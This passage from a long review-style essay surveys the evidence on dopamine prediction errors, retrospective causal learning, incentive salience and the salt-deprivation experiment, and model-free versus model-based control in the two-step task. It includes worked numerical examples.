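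Later experiments have extended the result. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) cites work showing that briefly silencing dopamine neurons mimics a negative prediction error. The 2019 review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes monkeys that saw one picture followed by juice and a burst of dopamine activity, and another followed by juice alone. The first picture came to excite dopamine neurons more, and the monkeys came to choose it. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020), mice judged a visual stimulus. Changing their dopamine activity at the outcome altered what they learned, but changing it at the stimulus did not.

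These experiments show that a well-timed dopamine burst can cause an animal to learn, but they do not establish what it learns. A rat that goes to the port when the light comes on may have learned that the light is valuable, or that sugar follows it.

### Evidence from people

Most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging. Researchers fit a learning model to a person's choices, calculate δ for every trial, and look for brain areas where the scanner signal rises and falls with it. The striatum is regularly one of these areas. Montague, King-Casas and Cohen (2006) reviewed studies that found consistent responses to rewards as different as squirts of juice and favourite cultural artefacts.

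But the scanner detects changes in blood oxygen over several seconds, not dopamine, and the striatum receives input from many neurons besides those that release dopamine. Also, because δ contains r, an area that responds only to reward will correlate with δ too. A convincing analysis has to show separately that the response increases with the reward received and shrinks as the expected reward grows, as it does in the monkey neurons.

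Drug studies test dopamine's role by altering its signalling. In 2006 Pessiglione and colleagues had healthy volunteers choose between symbols that won money with different probabilities. Some had taken L-DOPA, from which the brain makes dopamine, and others haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. The L-DOPA group chose the better symbol more often than the haloperidol group and had a larger prediction-error signal in the striatum. This is causal evidence, but the drugs act throughout the brain for hours, whereas the dopamine bursts recorded in monkeys lasted a fraction of a second. The drugs could also change how people use what they have learned.

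The closest human counterpart to the animal recordings comes from surgery for Parkinson's disease. In 2016 Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine in the striatum of 17 patients several times a second while they played an investment game. Dudhabhate and Costa count this among the replications of the prediction-error finding in other species, but dopamine followed a mixture of the ordinary prediction error and a comparison with what the patient would have won by betting differently. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so these patients may not be typical.

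The human results therefore fit the theory but test it much less rigorously than the animal experiments do. Nobody has repeated Steinberg's experiment in people, and few researchers would interpret a blood-oxygen signal in the striatum as a dopamine prediction error without the animal work.

### Many neurons, many errors

Even in the 1997 paper, only 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons showed the responses. Later work found that dopamine neurons differ in their genes, targets and activity, and that some respond to movement. Dudhabhate and Costa locate the clearest prediction errors in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the lower part of the striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. This matters for habits because the damage that made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation was in the upper, outer part, called the dorsolateral striatum, and an error signal in the nucleus accumbens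 is not yet evidence about what that region learns.

Some of the variety refines the theory. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in the size of reward at which their response turns from a dip into a burst. One explanation is that they learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue brings 1 or 0 equally often. A predictor with a learning rate of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones settles where the two balance:

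0.3 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V, so V = 0.75

With the rates swapped, the predictor settles at 0.25. An animal with many such predictors would learn the spread of possible rewards as well as the average, which is why this is called distributional coding.

Neurons may also differ in γ. Masset and colleagues found in 2025 that some dopamine neurons in mice discount delayed reward much more steeply than others. For a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step, a predictor with γ at 0.9 gives 0.81 and one with γ at 0.5 gives 0.25. A prediction of 0.81 from the first could also mean an immediate reward of 0.81, but then the second would give 0.81 too, so the two predictions together provide some information about when the reward will come. In both refinements, each neuron still computes a reward prediction error, and neither refinement requires information about what the reward is.

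Other findings are harder to fit to the theory. In 2013, researchers saw dopamine climb steadily as animals approached a reward they fully expected, when the prediction error should have been zero. The theory can explain this if the animal's sense of value rises more and more steeply near the goal, so that each step produces a small positive error. Dudhabhate and Costa call this a straightforward adjustment. A critic might reply that a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any recording.

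### Learning backward from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens is not a reward prediction error at all. In their account, an animal that receives something important looks back in memory for what came before it. Suppose a tone sounds ten times in an hour and water follows each time, but ten more drops of water come without a tone. Looking forward, the chance of water after a tone is 1. Looking backward, the chance that a tone came before water is 0.5. The animal can turn the backward figure into the forward one with Bayes' rule:

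p(water | tone) = p(tone | water) × p(water) / p(tone) = 0.5 × 20/10 = 1

Dopamine then marks the events whose causes are worth learning, including cues that have come to predict reward. Jeong and colleagues call the quantity ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. Their simulations reproduced the classic results, including blocking, so the two theories had to be compared in new situations. The team ran eleven tests in mice, measuring dopamine with a fluorescent sensor.

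In the simplest test, mice that had never done a laboratory task received drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, although they licked eagerly from the first drop. A reward prediction error should instead be largest for the first drop, which is the most surprising, and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place.

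In another test, mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a tone, and the experimenters then permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. If dopamine signals reward prediction error, its response to the tone should have shrunk, because a later reward is worth less, and it should have dipped at 3 seconds, when the expected sugar didn't come. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but their dopamine showed neither change. It did dip in a separate experiment when the experimenters withheld a reward.

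The team also looked for a gradual shift of the error backward in time from the reward and did not find one, though another group had reported such a shift the same year. Finally, they trained mice on two cues in a row followed by sugar, and suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. If mice learn the value of the first cue from the error at the second, they should have learned nothing about the first cue. But all of them learned the task and developed a dopamine response to the first cue.

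Jeong and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out every prediction-error model, because researchers are free to choose a model's states. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), the first major reply, addressed this point. Mice first learned that water followed odour A on 75% of trials. One group then also received free water on trials that had been blank. A second group received the same extra water, but only after odour C.

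In both groups, the amount by which odour A raised the chance of water fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The backward association also fell equally in both, since half of the rewards now came without A. But only the mice given unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell much more than the other group's.

A temporal-difference model can explain the contrast if it treats the time between trials as a state with its own value. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable. In the worked trial above, raising the value of waiting from 0 to 0.4 would cut the error at the light from 0.9 to 0.5, even if the light's value stayed the same. When odour C announces the extra water, most of the value goes to C, and waiting gains little.

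*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the retrospective account by proposing that mice may treat different odours that lead to the same water as partly interchangeable. On this explanation, some odour still came before every reward in the group with odour C, so the general association between odour and water survived and protected what the mice had learned about odour A. Replacing C with a sound or a touch might test this explanation, because mice should be less likely to confuse either with an odour.

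Qian's explanation also has difficulty accounting for the licking. In the model, free water lowers the prediction error at odour A, although the odour still predicts water as well as before. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) found that the licking followed dopamine rather than the learned value. To explain behaviour, the model therefore needs the added assumption that dopamine also drives responding directly, an idea related to theories of dopamine and wanting.

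### The time between rewards

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found a new problem for the standard models. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water. With about 60 seconds between trials, they needed 94 trials on average before they began to lick at the tone. With 600 seconds between trials, they needed about nine. With the longer interval, the dopamine response to the tone also appeared after 3.6 trials instead of 36. Total training time was about the same in both groups, so the extra trials in the 60-second group had apparently not sped up learning.

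The mice with long gaps also had fewer trials each day, which might have kept them thirstier or given them more nights to consolidate what they learned. But mice given only six trials a day at 60-second intervals learned as slowly as the original 60-second group. Adding other tones to the long gaps did not slow learning. The proportional rule held for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds but not for gaps of an hour, when mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the predicted 1.3.

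This rule follows from ANCCR without an extra assumption. The animal updates the backward association only when a reward comes, but it continuously tracks how common tones and rewards are. To base both on the same stretch of the past, it has to learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. In temporal-difference learning, the learning rate α is a free parameter. Burke and colleagues tried a version in which α grew with the time between rewards. It came close to matching the mice's behaviour, but it still needed more total time to learn when rewards were far apart, and it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses.

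This counts against the particular temporal-difference models tested, and models with a different set of states might do better. The result is still serious, because the standard theory gave no reason to expect such a simple rule. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024) also treated timing as central. In its analysis, learning depends on how far a cue changes the rate of reward from the overall rate in the box, and the dopamine response to the cue reflects this change.

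If the retrospective account is correct, dopamine still drives learning, but it helps the animal learn which events lead to which rewards. A cached value contains no such knowledge of outcomes, so the claim that the brain learns cached values from reward prediction errors would lose its best evidence. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference framework significantly or to abandon it. For now, no single version of either account explains all of these experiments.

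### Errors that use knowledge of the task

Even researchers who accept prediction errors have found dopamine signals that depend on more than past reward. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018) studied mice that received rewards of different sizes in blocks, with the same odour at the start of every trial. Suppose the mice know blocks of 1 drop and blocks of 10, and a new block begins with 4 drops. A simple learner would adjust its average expectation slightly and still respond more strongly to larger rewards on the next trial. A mouse that knows about the blocks might infer that this is probably a small one and expect about 1 drop, so another 4 would be more than it expected. After 7 drops, it might infer a large block and expect nearly 10, so another 7 would be less than it expected. On the second trial of a block, the dopamine responses fitted prediction errors calculated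 from beliefs about the block, and did not rise steadily with reward size as a simple learner's would.

*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) extended this to actions. Mice chose between two options, and the better option changed without warning. Models that updated the probability of a change matched both the mice's choices and their dopamine release better than models that did not.

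These results do not rule out cached values, because the animal may use inference to work out which state it is in and then look up a stored value for that state. The inference also doesn't have to come from an explicit model of the task. Qian and colleagues trained artificial neural networks with temporal-difference errors alone, and the networks developed states much like the best ones the researchers had designed by hand. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023) makes a similar case for tasks in which part of the situation is hidden.

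Devaluation gives a sharper test, as it does for behaviour. Dudhabhate and Costa cite a 2016 experiment in which devaluing one reward immediately reduced the dopamine error responses associated with it. The interpretation depends on whether the response is to the reward or to its cue. A weaker response to a food pellet itself can be explained without a model, because a full rat gets less reward from the pellet. A weaker response to the pellet's cue, before the rat has eaten another one, would require the rat to know which food the cue predicts.

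There is also evidence that dopamine neurons respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value. A purely model-free system should produce an error of zero when one drink is swapped for another of equal value. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that groups of these neurons carry information about what was unexpected.

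*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) goes furthest, because it reinterprets the stimulation experiments. In three experiments, researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned sequences of events, sometimes with no reward involved. The rats learned to connect cues with the events that came next, whether those were rewards or worthless cues, but the cues did not acquire value. By this reading, Steinberg's artificial bursts may have taught the rats that the light meant sugar. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) reviews a growing body of work on this kind of learning.

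The dopamine signal does resemble the reward prediction error δ and can drive learning, but researchers can no longer safely assume that a purely model-free system produces it.

### What the error could train

Even if the signal is a reward prediction error, the formula does not specify how the brain uses it. Schultz and colleagues proposed in 1997 that it could both improve predictions of reward and guide the choice of actions. The same burst could raise the value of a state, raise the Q-value of an action, or strengthen the tendency to act without storing any value for the action. Steinberg's rats had to enter the port during the cue to get their sugar. They later went there in response to the light alone, which could be because the bursts had raised the value of the light, the value of going to the port, or just the tendency to go.

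## Wanting that changes without new learning, from 1998

These explanations of why Steinberg's rats went to the port all assume that dopamine changed something the rats had learned. But dopamine may also affect motivation immediately, without new learning. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) asked whether dopamine produces the pleasure of a reward, teaches an animal to predict it, or makes it attractive. They argued that dopamine only makes rewards attractive, and they called this attraction *incentive salience*. Cues for a reward can have it too, as when the smell of a bakery draws in someone who was not thinking about food.

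Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls incentive salience "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which depends on expectations about what an action will achieve. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward, and Berridge thinks this reaction can occur without a conscious feeling.

### Wanting, liking and learning

In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge, believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Animals on drugs that block dopamine receptors gradually stop working for food, as if it no longer tasted good. To test this belief, Berridge's laboratory needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on effort, so it used facial reactions. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats react similarly. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer tried to eat, but they reacted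 to sweetness as positively as ever. Electrical stimulation that promoted dopamine release made rats eat eagerly without increasing their pleasure reactions.

Similarly, blocking dopamine receptors in people lowers how much they say they want more of a food or drug, but not how much they say they like it. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who say they want more may be reporting a considered preference rather than incentive salience.

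Addiction is the best-known example of wanting without liking. In Berridge's account, repeated drug use can make the dopamine system overreact to drug cues for years, so the urge to take the drug grows even if the pleasure fades. Some patients with Parkinson's disease develop similar urges to gamble or shop when they take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. The urges usually decline when the dose falls, and the patients do not seem to enjoy these activities more than before.

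A different kind of experiment separates wanting from learning. A sound that predicts sugar makes a rat press a lever for sugar more often, just as the shapes made Eder's stockbrokers press more for their currencies. Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which releases dopamine there, makes this increase much larger. Between sounds the rat presses no more than usual, even though its dopamine stays high. No sugar arrives during the test, so the rat has no chance to learn that the sound or the lever is worth more.

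Berridge and Robinson were right that dopamine can affect motivation directly, but they also denied that it causes learning. Steinberg's experiment in 2013 showed that a dopamine burst can cause learning, so dopamine may well do both.

### The salt experiment

If bodily state can change the pull of a cue without new learning, it might even make a repulsive cue attractive. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this in 12 rats. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the 1998 review.)

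A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. In this kind of learning, called *Pavlovian*, a cue predicts an outcome whatever the animal does. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

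After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had presumably never been in this state. The next day the levers came out again, without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, while their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change.

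The rats tasted the strong saltwater again only after this test, and they now reacted to it mostly with pleasure. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong saltwater since the day of the test.

If the rats relied on a cached value, they would keep avoiding the salt lever. With a reward of −1 for the saltwater and a learning rate of 0.1, the lever's value after 50 pairings is −0.995. The injections cause no prediction errors, so the value is still −0.995 when the lever next appears. As the test continues without saltwater, the value rises toward zero but cannot become positive. Even if a squirt of saltwater with a reward of +1 had followed the lever each time, it would have taken seven squirts for the value to rise above zero.

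Treating "lever out while short of salt" as a new state with its own cached value would not by itself explain the result. A new state either starts at zero, so the rats should ignore the lever, or takes its value from similar states, which were all bad. Cached values might still explain the result if the rats had sometimes been slightly short of salt while growing up, had enjoyed the traces of salt in their food, and had generalised from this experience to the strong saltwater. Steven Byrnes raises this possibility in the online essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*. He does not think it is the likeliest explanation, but the experiment does not exclude it.

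The evidence that dopamine causes the change is weaker than the evidence that the change occurs. In separate rats, presenting the salt lever during salt deprivation raised a marker of neural activity in the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens more than deprivation alone did, but this marker does not measure dopamine release. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt when a rat lacks sodium, but also that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the rats' appetite for salt.

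### Evaluating a cue in the present bodily state

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for such changes. Their model keeps the cached value and adjusts it by a factor κ (kappa), which stands for the current state of the body and brain. In the version that fits the salt experiment, the immediate part of the cue's value becomes

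r + log κ

where r is the learned worth of the outcome. In the rats' normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the lever is still worth −1. If salt deprivation raises κ to about 7.4, the logarithm is 2 and the lever is worth +1.

The difficulty is that κ has to rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever. A cached value of −1 does not record that the bad thing was salt. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, therefore regard the formula as a description of the change and not an explanation of how the brain produces it. Dayan had helped to write the 1997 paper on dopamine and prediction errors, and researchers had mostly assumed since then that Pavlovian learning was model-free. Dayan and Berridge argue that some of it is model-based. On their account the lever brings to mind the taste of salt, and the brain evaluates that taste for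 the body's present needs:

value of the cue = sum over outcomes of (chance of the outcome given the cue × its worth in the present state)

If the salt lever always predicts salt, its value is 1 × (−1) in the normal state and 1 × (+1) in salt deprivation. The sugar lever predicts a different taste, so its value stays the same.

The +1 still needs explaining, because in most model-based algorithms the agent remembers how good an outcome was, and these rats had only bad memories of strong salt. The ability must be partly inborn, since an animal that had to learn by trial and error that it needed salt might die first. The mechanism may also be fairly simple. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment in which rats without a cortex still revalued what they had learned about salt, but they admit that they cannot fully explain the computation.

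*Reward Bases* (2024) proposes a mechanism that needs less computation. In this model, the brain stores a separate cached value for each type of reward and weights each by the current need for it. For the salt lever, the stored value might be 1 for salt and 0 for sugar. If the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1, the lever becomes attractive at once, and the sugar lever is unaffected. The model also explains why, in one experiment, devaluing a reward reduced the dopamine response to its lever the first time the lever reappeared. Ordinary temporal-difference learning cannot explain this. But the model's values are not cached values in the usual sense, because they record the type of reward.

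Dayan and Berridge also have to explain why cues sometimes still motivate animals after the outcome has been devalued. They suggest that long training can make the predicted outcome less specific, so that a cue for watermelon comes to predict something juicy and pleasant. A rat with such a vague prediction would keep responding after watermelon had made it ill, and a researcher using a devaluation test would wrongly conclude that it had a model-free habit. Information from another source might help distinguish a vague prediction from a cached value. Someone who smells cooking in the street can feel hungry without knowing what the food is, but may lose interest after reading that street food in that city is unhygienic. A cached value for the smell would not change after reading this.

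### When an animal must taste the outcome first

Unlike the animals in the salt experiment, animals in lever-pressing experiments usually have to learn which rewards meet a new bodily need. In the late 1980s Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to earn sugar water with one action and food pellets with another. They then made the rats thirsty and tested them without either reward. Sugar water is much more useful than dry pellets to a thirsty rat, but the rats favoured the action that had earned it only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson called this process *incentive learning*, in which an animal finds out how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state.

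Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same when thirst decreased. Half of their 32 rats tried a flavoured drink while thirsty, and half tried it after drinking all the water they wanted. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. In the final test, pressing the lever produced nothing, and half of each group were no longer thirsty.

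| State when the rats first tried the drink | State in the final test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Rats that had only tried the drink while thirsty kept pressing for it when they were no longer thirsty, while rats that had also tried it when not thirsty pressed less.

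A second experiment suggests that the persistent pressing was not a habit. Rats earned one drink with a lever and another with a chain, having previously tried one drink when thirsty and the other when not thirsty. Once they were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that earned the drink they had tried when not thirsty. Until then they had performed both actions only while thirsty, so both cached values should have stayed high. The rats must have known which action brought which drink and remembered how good that drink was when they weren't thirsty. They were therefore planning, but this kind of planning relies on remembering how good an outcome was, and the animal may not have a memory that fits its present state.

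The anomaly is therefore that a Pavlovian cue can change its value at once, while a planned action often can't. Salt being unlike other rewards doesn't fully explain this difference. Byrnes describes a 1983 experiment in which one group of rats pressed a lever for salty water and got plain water free, while another group got the reverse. After the experimenters deprived the rats of salt, both groups pressed equally often. The need for salt affected their pressing, but which drink the lever had earned did not. Being in a box where they had drunk salty water was apparently enough to make them press. So the rats in the earlier experiment, which had pressed for a salty solution and pressed more once they lacked salt, need not have been planning to get salt.

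Byrnes suggests that delay matters. In the salt experiment, the saltwater arrived the moment the lever withdrew, whereas rats that press a lever for food have to walk to the food tray and open its flap. In a 1992 study by Balleine, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but seldom opened the flap. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon and was later sick from too much wine, then set off the next morning to find more watermelon and felt nauseous only when close enough to see it.

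Dayan and Berridge take another possible explanation from a 2005 paper. The planning system may already have an estimate of the outcome's new value, but the estimate is uncertain in an unfamiliar state, so a habit controls the action until the animal has tasted the outcome. This would explain the persistent pressing without assuming that the two kinds of learning contain different information.

Chemical evidence also points to two processes. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. A sound that predicted sugar no longer made them press more. In a second experiment, some rats were given the drug and others were not, and all of them tasted sugar when they were much hungrier than they had been in training. The drug did not reduce how eagerly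 the rats licked the sugar. The next day, without the drug, the treated rats worked harder for sugar, just as the untreated rats did. Blocking dopamine had not stopped them from learning that sugar is better when they are hungry, even though it had abolished the sound's effect on pressing.

### Neither a habit nor a plan

Motivation can arise in at least one way that involves neither habit nor planning, as the salt-deprived rats showed when they approached the lever. They had avoided it throughout training, and their approach depended on what salt was worth to them now, so they weren't acting out of habit. The saltwater had always come whatever they did, so they weren't carrying out a plan to get it either. Dayan and Berridge think the rats would probably have responded in the same way even if approaching the lever had made the outcome worse.

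An animal can thus use knowledge of outcomes without choosing an action for its consequences, although the usual pairing of model-based with goal-directed treats the two as the same. In a devaluation test, a rat that is full may press less for food because the cues in the box motivate it less. Experiments with two actions and two rewards in the same box avoid this problem. The box predicts both rewards equally, so its cues cannot explain why the rat gives up only one action.

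In people, the evidence for this route is incomplete. *Anything You Can Do, You Can Do Better* notes that reward cues increase effort in humans as well as rodents. Berridge cites reports that people short of salt for the first time may feel slightly ill without craving it, until they come across salt and want to eat it by the handful. But these people had enjoyed salty food all their lives, so they had good memories of it. A human version of the salt experiment would need a taste the participants had always found disgusting and a bodily need they had never felt. It would also have to keep them from working out that the taste might now be good for them, since they could then approach the cue as part of a plan.

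## The 2005 proposal that habits are model-free values, and the two-step task

By the early 2000s, devaluation tests had separated habits from goal-directed actions in rats, and recordings from dopamine neurons suggested that the brain learns cached values. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan combined these two lines of research in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They proposed that the brain selects habits by their cached values and goal-directed actions by searching through what each option leads to. They placed the caching controller in the dorsolateral striatum, with dopamine as its teaching signal, and the searching controller in the prefrontal cortex, probably together with the dorsomedial striatum. This fitted lesion experiments in which rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stayed goal-directed, while rats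 with damage to the prefrontal cortex ignored devaluation.

### The devaluation test in numbers

Suppose pressing a lever brings food with a probability of 0.8, and the food is worth 1. Both controllers assign pressing a value of 0.8. The food then becomes worthless. During the test, pressing produces nothing, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each press reduces the cached value by a tenth.

| Presses in the test | Model-based value, food now worthless | Cached value, food now worthless | Cached value, food still good |
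|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The two cached columns are identical, which matters because experimenters compare rats that dislike the food with rats that still like it. If both groups rely on cached values, they will press less and less as the test goes on, but they will press equally often, and researchers would call their pressing a habit.

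### Control by the less uncertain

Daw and colleagues also had to explain why rats use one controller after a little training and the other after a lot. They proposed that whichever controller has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value controls that action.

Uncertainty here means ignorance, which is different from risk. Suppose a lever pays off half the time, and a rat starts with no idea how often it does. After five rewards in ten presses, the rat's best estimate is 0.5, with a variance of 0.019. After fifty rewards in a hundred presses, the estimate is still 0.5, but the variance has dropped to 0.0024. Each press is as risky as before, but the rat has a better idea of the lever's value.

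Early in training, searching makes better use of limited experience. A rat that finds food in the tray after pressing a lever can immediately work out by searching that the lever is worth pressing. The caching controller first raises the value of going to the tray, and needs more trials to pass that value back to the lever. But searching several steps ahead usually means skipping some possibilities, which causes errors that practice does not remove. Daw and colleagues represented these errors as noise that builds up with each step. Retrieving a cached value adds no such noise. Both controllers' estimates always remain somewhat uncertain, because older experience is given less weight in case the world has changed.

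Some invented figures show how this explains the effect of overtraining. After 10 rewarded trials, the variance might be 0.03 for searching and 0.04 for caching. If the food becomes worthless at this point, the searching controller determines behavior because its variance is lower. It gives pressing a value of 0, so the rat stops. After 100 trials, the variances might be 0.015 for searching and 0.01 for caching. If the food becomes worthless then, the rat keeps pressing, because the caching controller now determines behavior and still gives pressing a value of 0.8.

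In the simulations, caching took over control of the lever from searching in this way. Searching kept control of going to the food tray, because that action is one step closer to the food and needs less searching. Searching also kept control of the lever when the simulated rat had two actions for two foods, since the rat then had less experience of each. Real rats with two levers and two foods do tend to stay goal-directed. The evidence about the tray is weaker, because in the rat experiment that showed the effect, it was statistically reliable only when three groups were combined, two of which had brain damage.

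In this theory, both controllers choose actions to maximize the same rewards, and the cache takes over only where its estimate is likely to be more accurate. Habits are therefore not a failure of reason, unlike in economic accounts where an impulsive or emotional system interferes with a rational one.

The theory leaves out some of what researchers know about habits. The simulations break behaviour into separate trials, in which the rat chooses an action at each step but not how fast to press. The model therefore does not represent the difference between ratio and interval schedules, which affects how soon real rats become insensitive to devaluation. The simulations also assume that the habit controller stores values. A controller that stored only a tendency to press would be just as insensitive to devaluation, but the brain would then have no second estimate of value whose uncertainty it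 could compare with the planner's.

The 2005 paper also proposed that a habit controls an action until the rat has tasted the reward in its new bodily state. If so, rats whose caching system is disabled should change the action without having to taste the reward first, a prediction that could distinguish the theory from its rivals.

Other researchers have kept the two controllers and changed the rule for choosing between them. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) weighs the accuracy of planning against the time it takes. Dolan and Dayan point out that the brain may not need to choose between them. If the planning system trains the cached values, for instance by replaying examples to the model-free system, the model-free system may already do what the planner would have chosen. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*,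 note that nobody knows whether anything in the brain regulates how much each system contributes.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the two-step task to follow both controllers while people were still learning (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). The task is a game that in effect changes what an outcome is worth on every trial.

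Seventeen people each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round, they first chose between two boxes marked with Tibetan characters. One character usually led to a pair of boxes in one colour, say pink, and the other to a pair in another colour, say blue. These common transitions happened on 70% of rounds, and on the other 30% the choice led to the other colour (a rare transition). Players knew that each character usually led to one colour, but had to find out which. They then picked one of the two coloured boxes and won either money or nothing. Each coloured box had its own chance of paying, which drifted between 25% and 75% during the game, so players had to keep learning.

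Call the characters A and B, with A usually leading to pink and B to blue, and suppose that both colours are currently worth 0.5. A player chooses A, lands on blue through a rare transition, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of blue rises to 0.6. A model-based player now calculates:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

This player switches to B, the better way of getting back to blue. A model-free player ignores the colours when choosing between the characters. Choosing A led to a win, so its cached value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while B's stays at 0.5, and the player chooses A again. The same reasoning gives a prediction for every kind of round:

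| Previous round | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Stay | Stay |
| Rare transition, win | Stay | Switch |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Stay |

These are tendencies, since players do not always choose the higher-valued option. A model-free player shows an effect of winning, while a model-based player shows an interaction, meaning the effect of winning depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

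As a group, the players showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their choice, and the effect was larger after common transitions. Winning had an effect in 14 of the 17 players, and in 10 the effect depended on whether the transition was common or rare. Players also tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had won. In the best-fitting model, each character's value was a weighted average of its model-free and model-based values, with weights of 61% and 39% for the median player. In the example above, these weights give A a value of about 0.57 and B about 0.53, so the typical player would tend to stay with A.

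In the brain scans, prediction errors that included some model-based knowledge fitted activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum that includes the nucleus accumbens, better than purely model-free ones did. The model-based contribution was larger in people whose choices showed more planning. This was the bigger surprise, because researchers had linked this activity to model-free prediction errors, and a separate model-free system should have ignored the task's structure even in people who were planning. The effect was less clear at the start of each round, when activity reflected whether the previous round had paid but showed no reliable model-based effect across the group.

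Daw and colleagues suggested that the planning system may help train the model-free one. In actor-critic terms, the critic would use a model to calculate prediction errors, and the actor would use those errors to adjust its tendencies. The actor would gradually learn the actions that planning favours and could later perform them without planning. Planning would therefore produce the habit, and the brain would not need to store a value for the action. They also cautioned that the scanner signal combines several sources, so the model-based part might not come from dopamine.

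Other evidence supported the division into two systems. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, temporarily disrupted part of the right prefrontal cortex and found that model-free choices then dominated. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity. This is causal evidence that planning in the task depends on the prefrontal cortex, but it is less informative about what remains when planning fails.

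### Does model-free choice predict habit?

If the model-free part of people's choices reflects habit, it should grow with practice. Daw and colleagues saw no such trend during their experiment, but they had not expected one, because under the 2005 theory constantly changing rewards should keep the planner involved. Longer training has not produced the trend either. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that training left the balance largely unchanged, and in 2015 Economides and colleagues found that extended training made people more model-based.

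Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) ran a more direct test in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, giving the same people both the two-step task and a devaluation test. Ninety people recruited online alternated between two versions of the two-step task, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, they learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more coins of that kind would earn them nothing. They then had 20 more trials, ten in each version, without seeing the results. The sensible response was to make no choice on the ten trials for the worthless coin. Responding on all ten would waste 10 cents, and the average bonus was only 53 cents.

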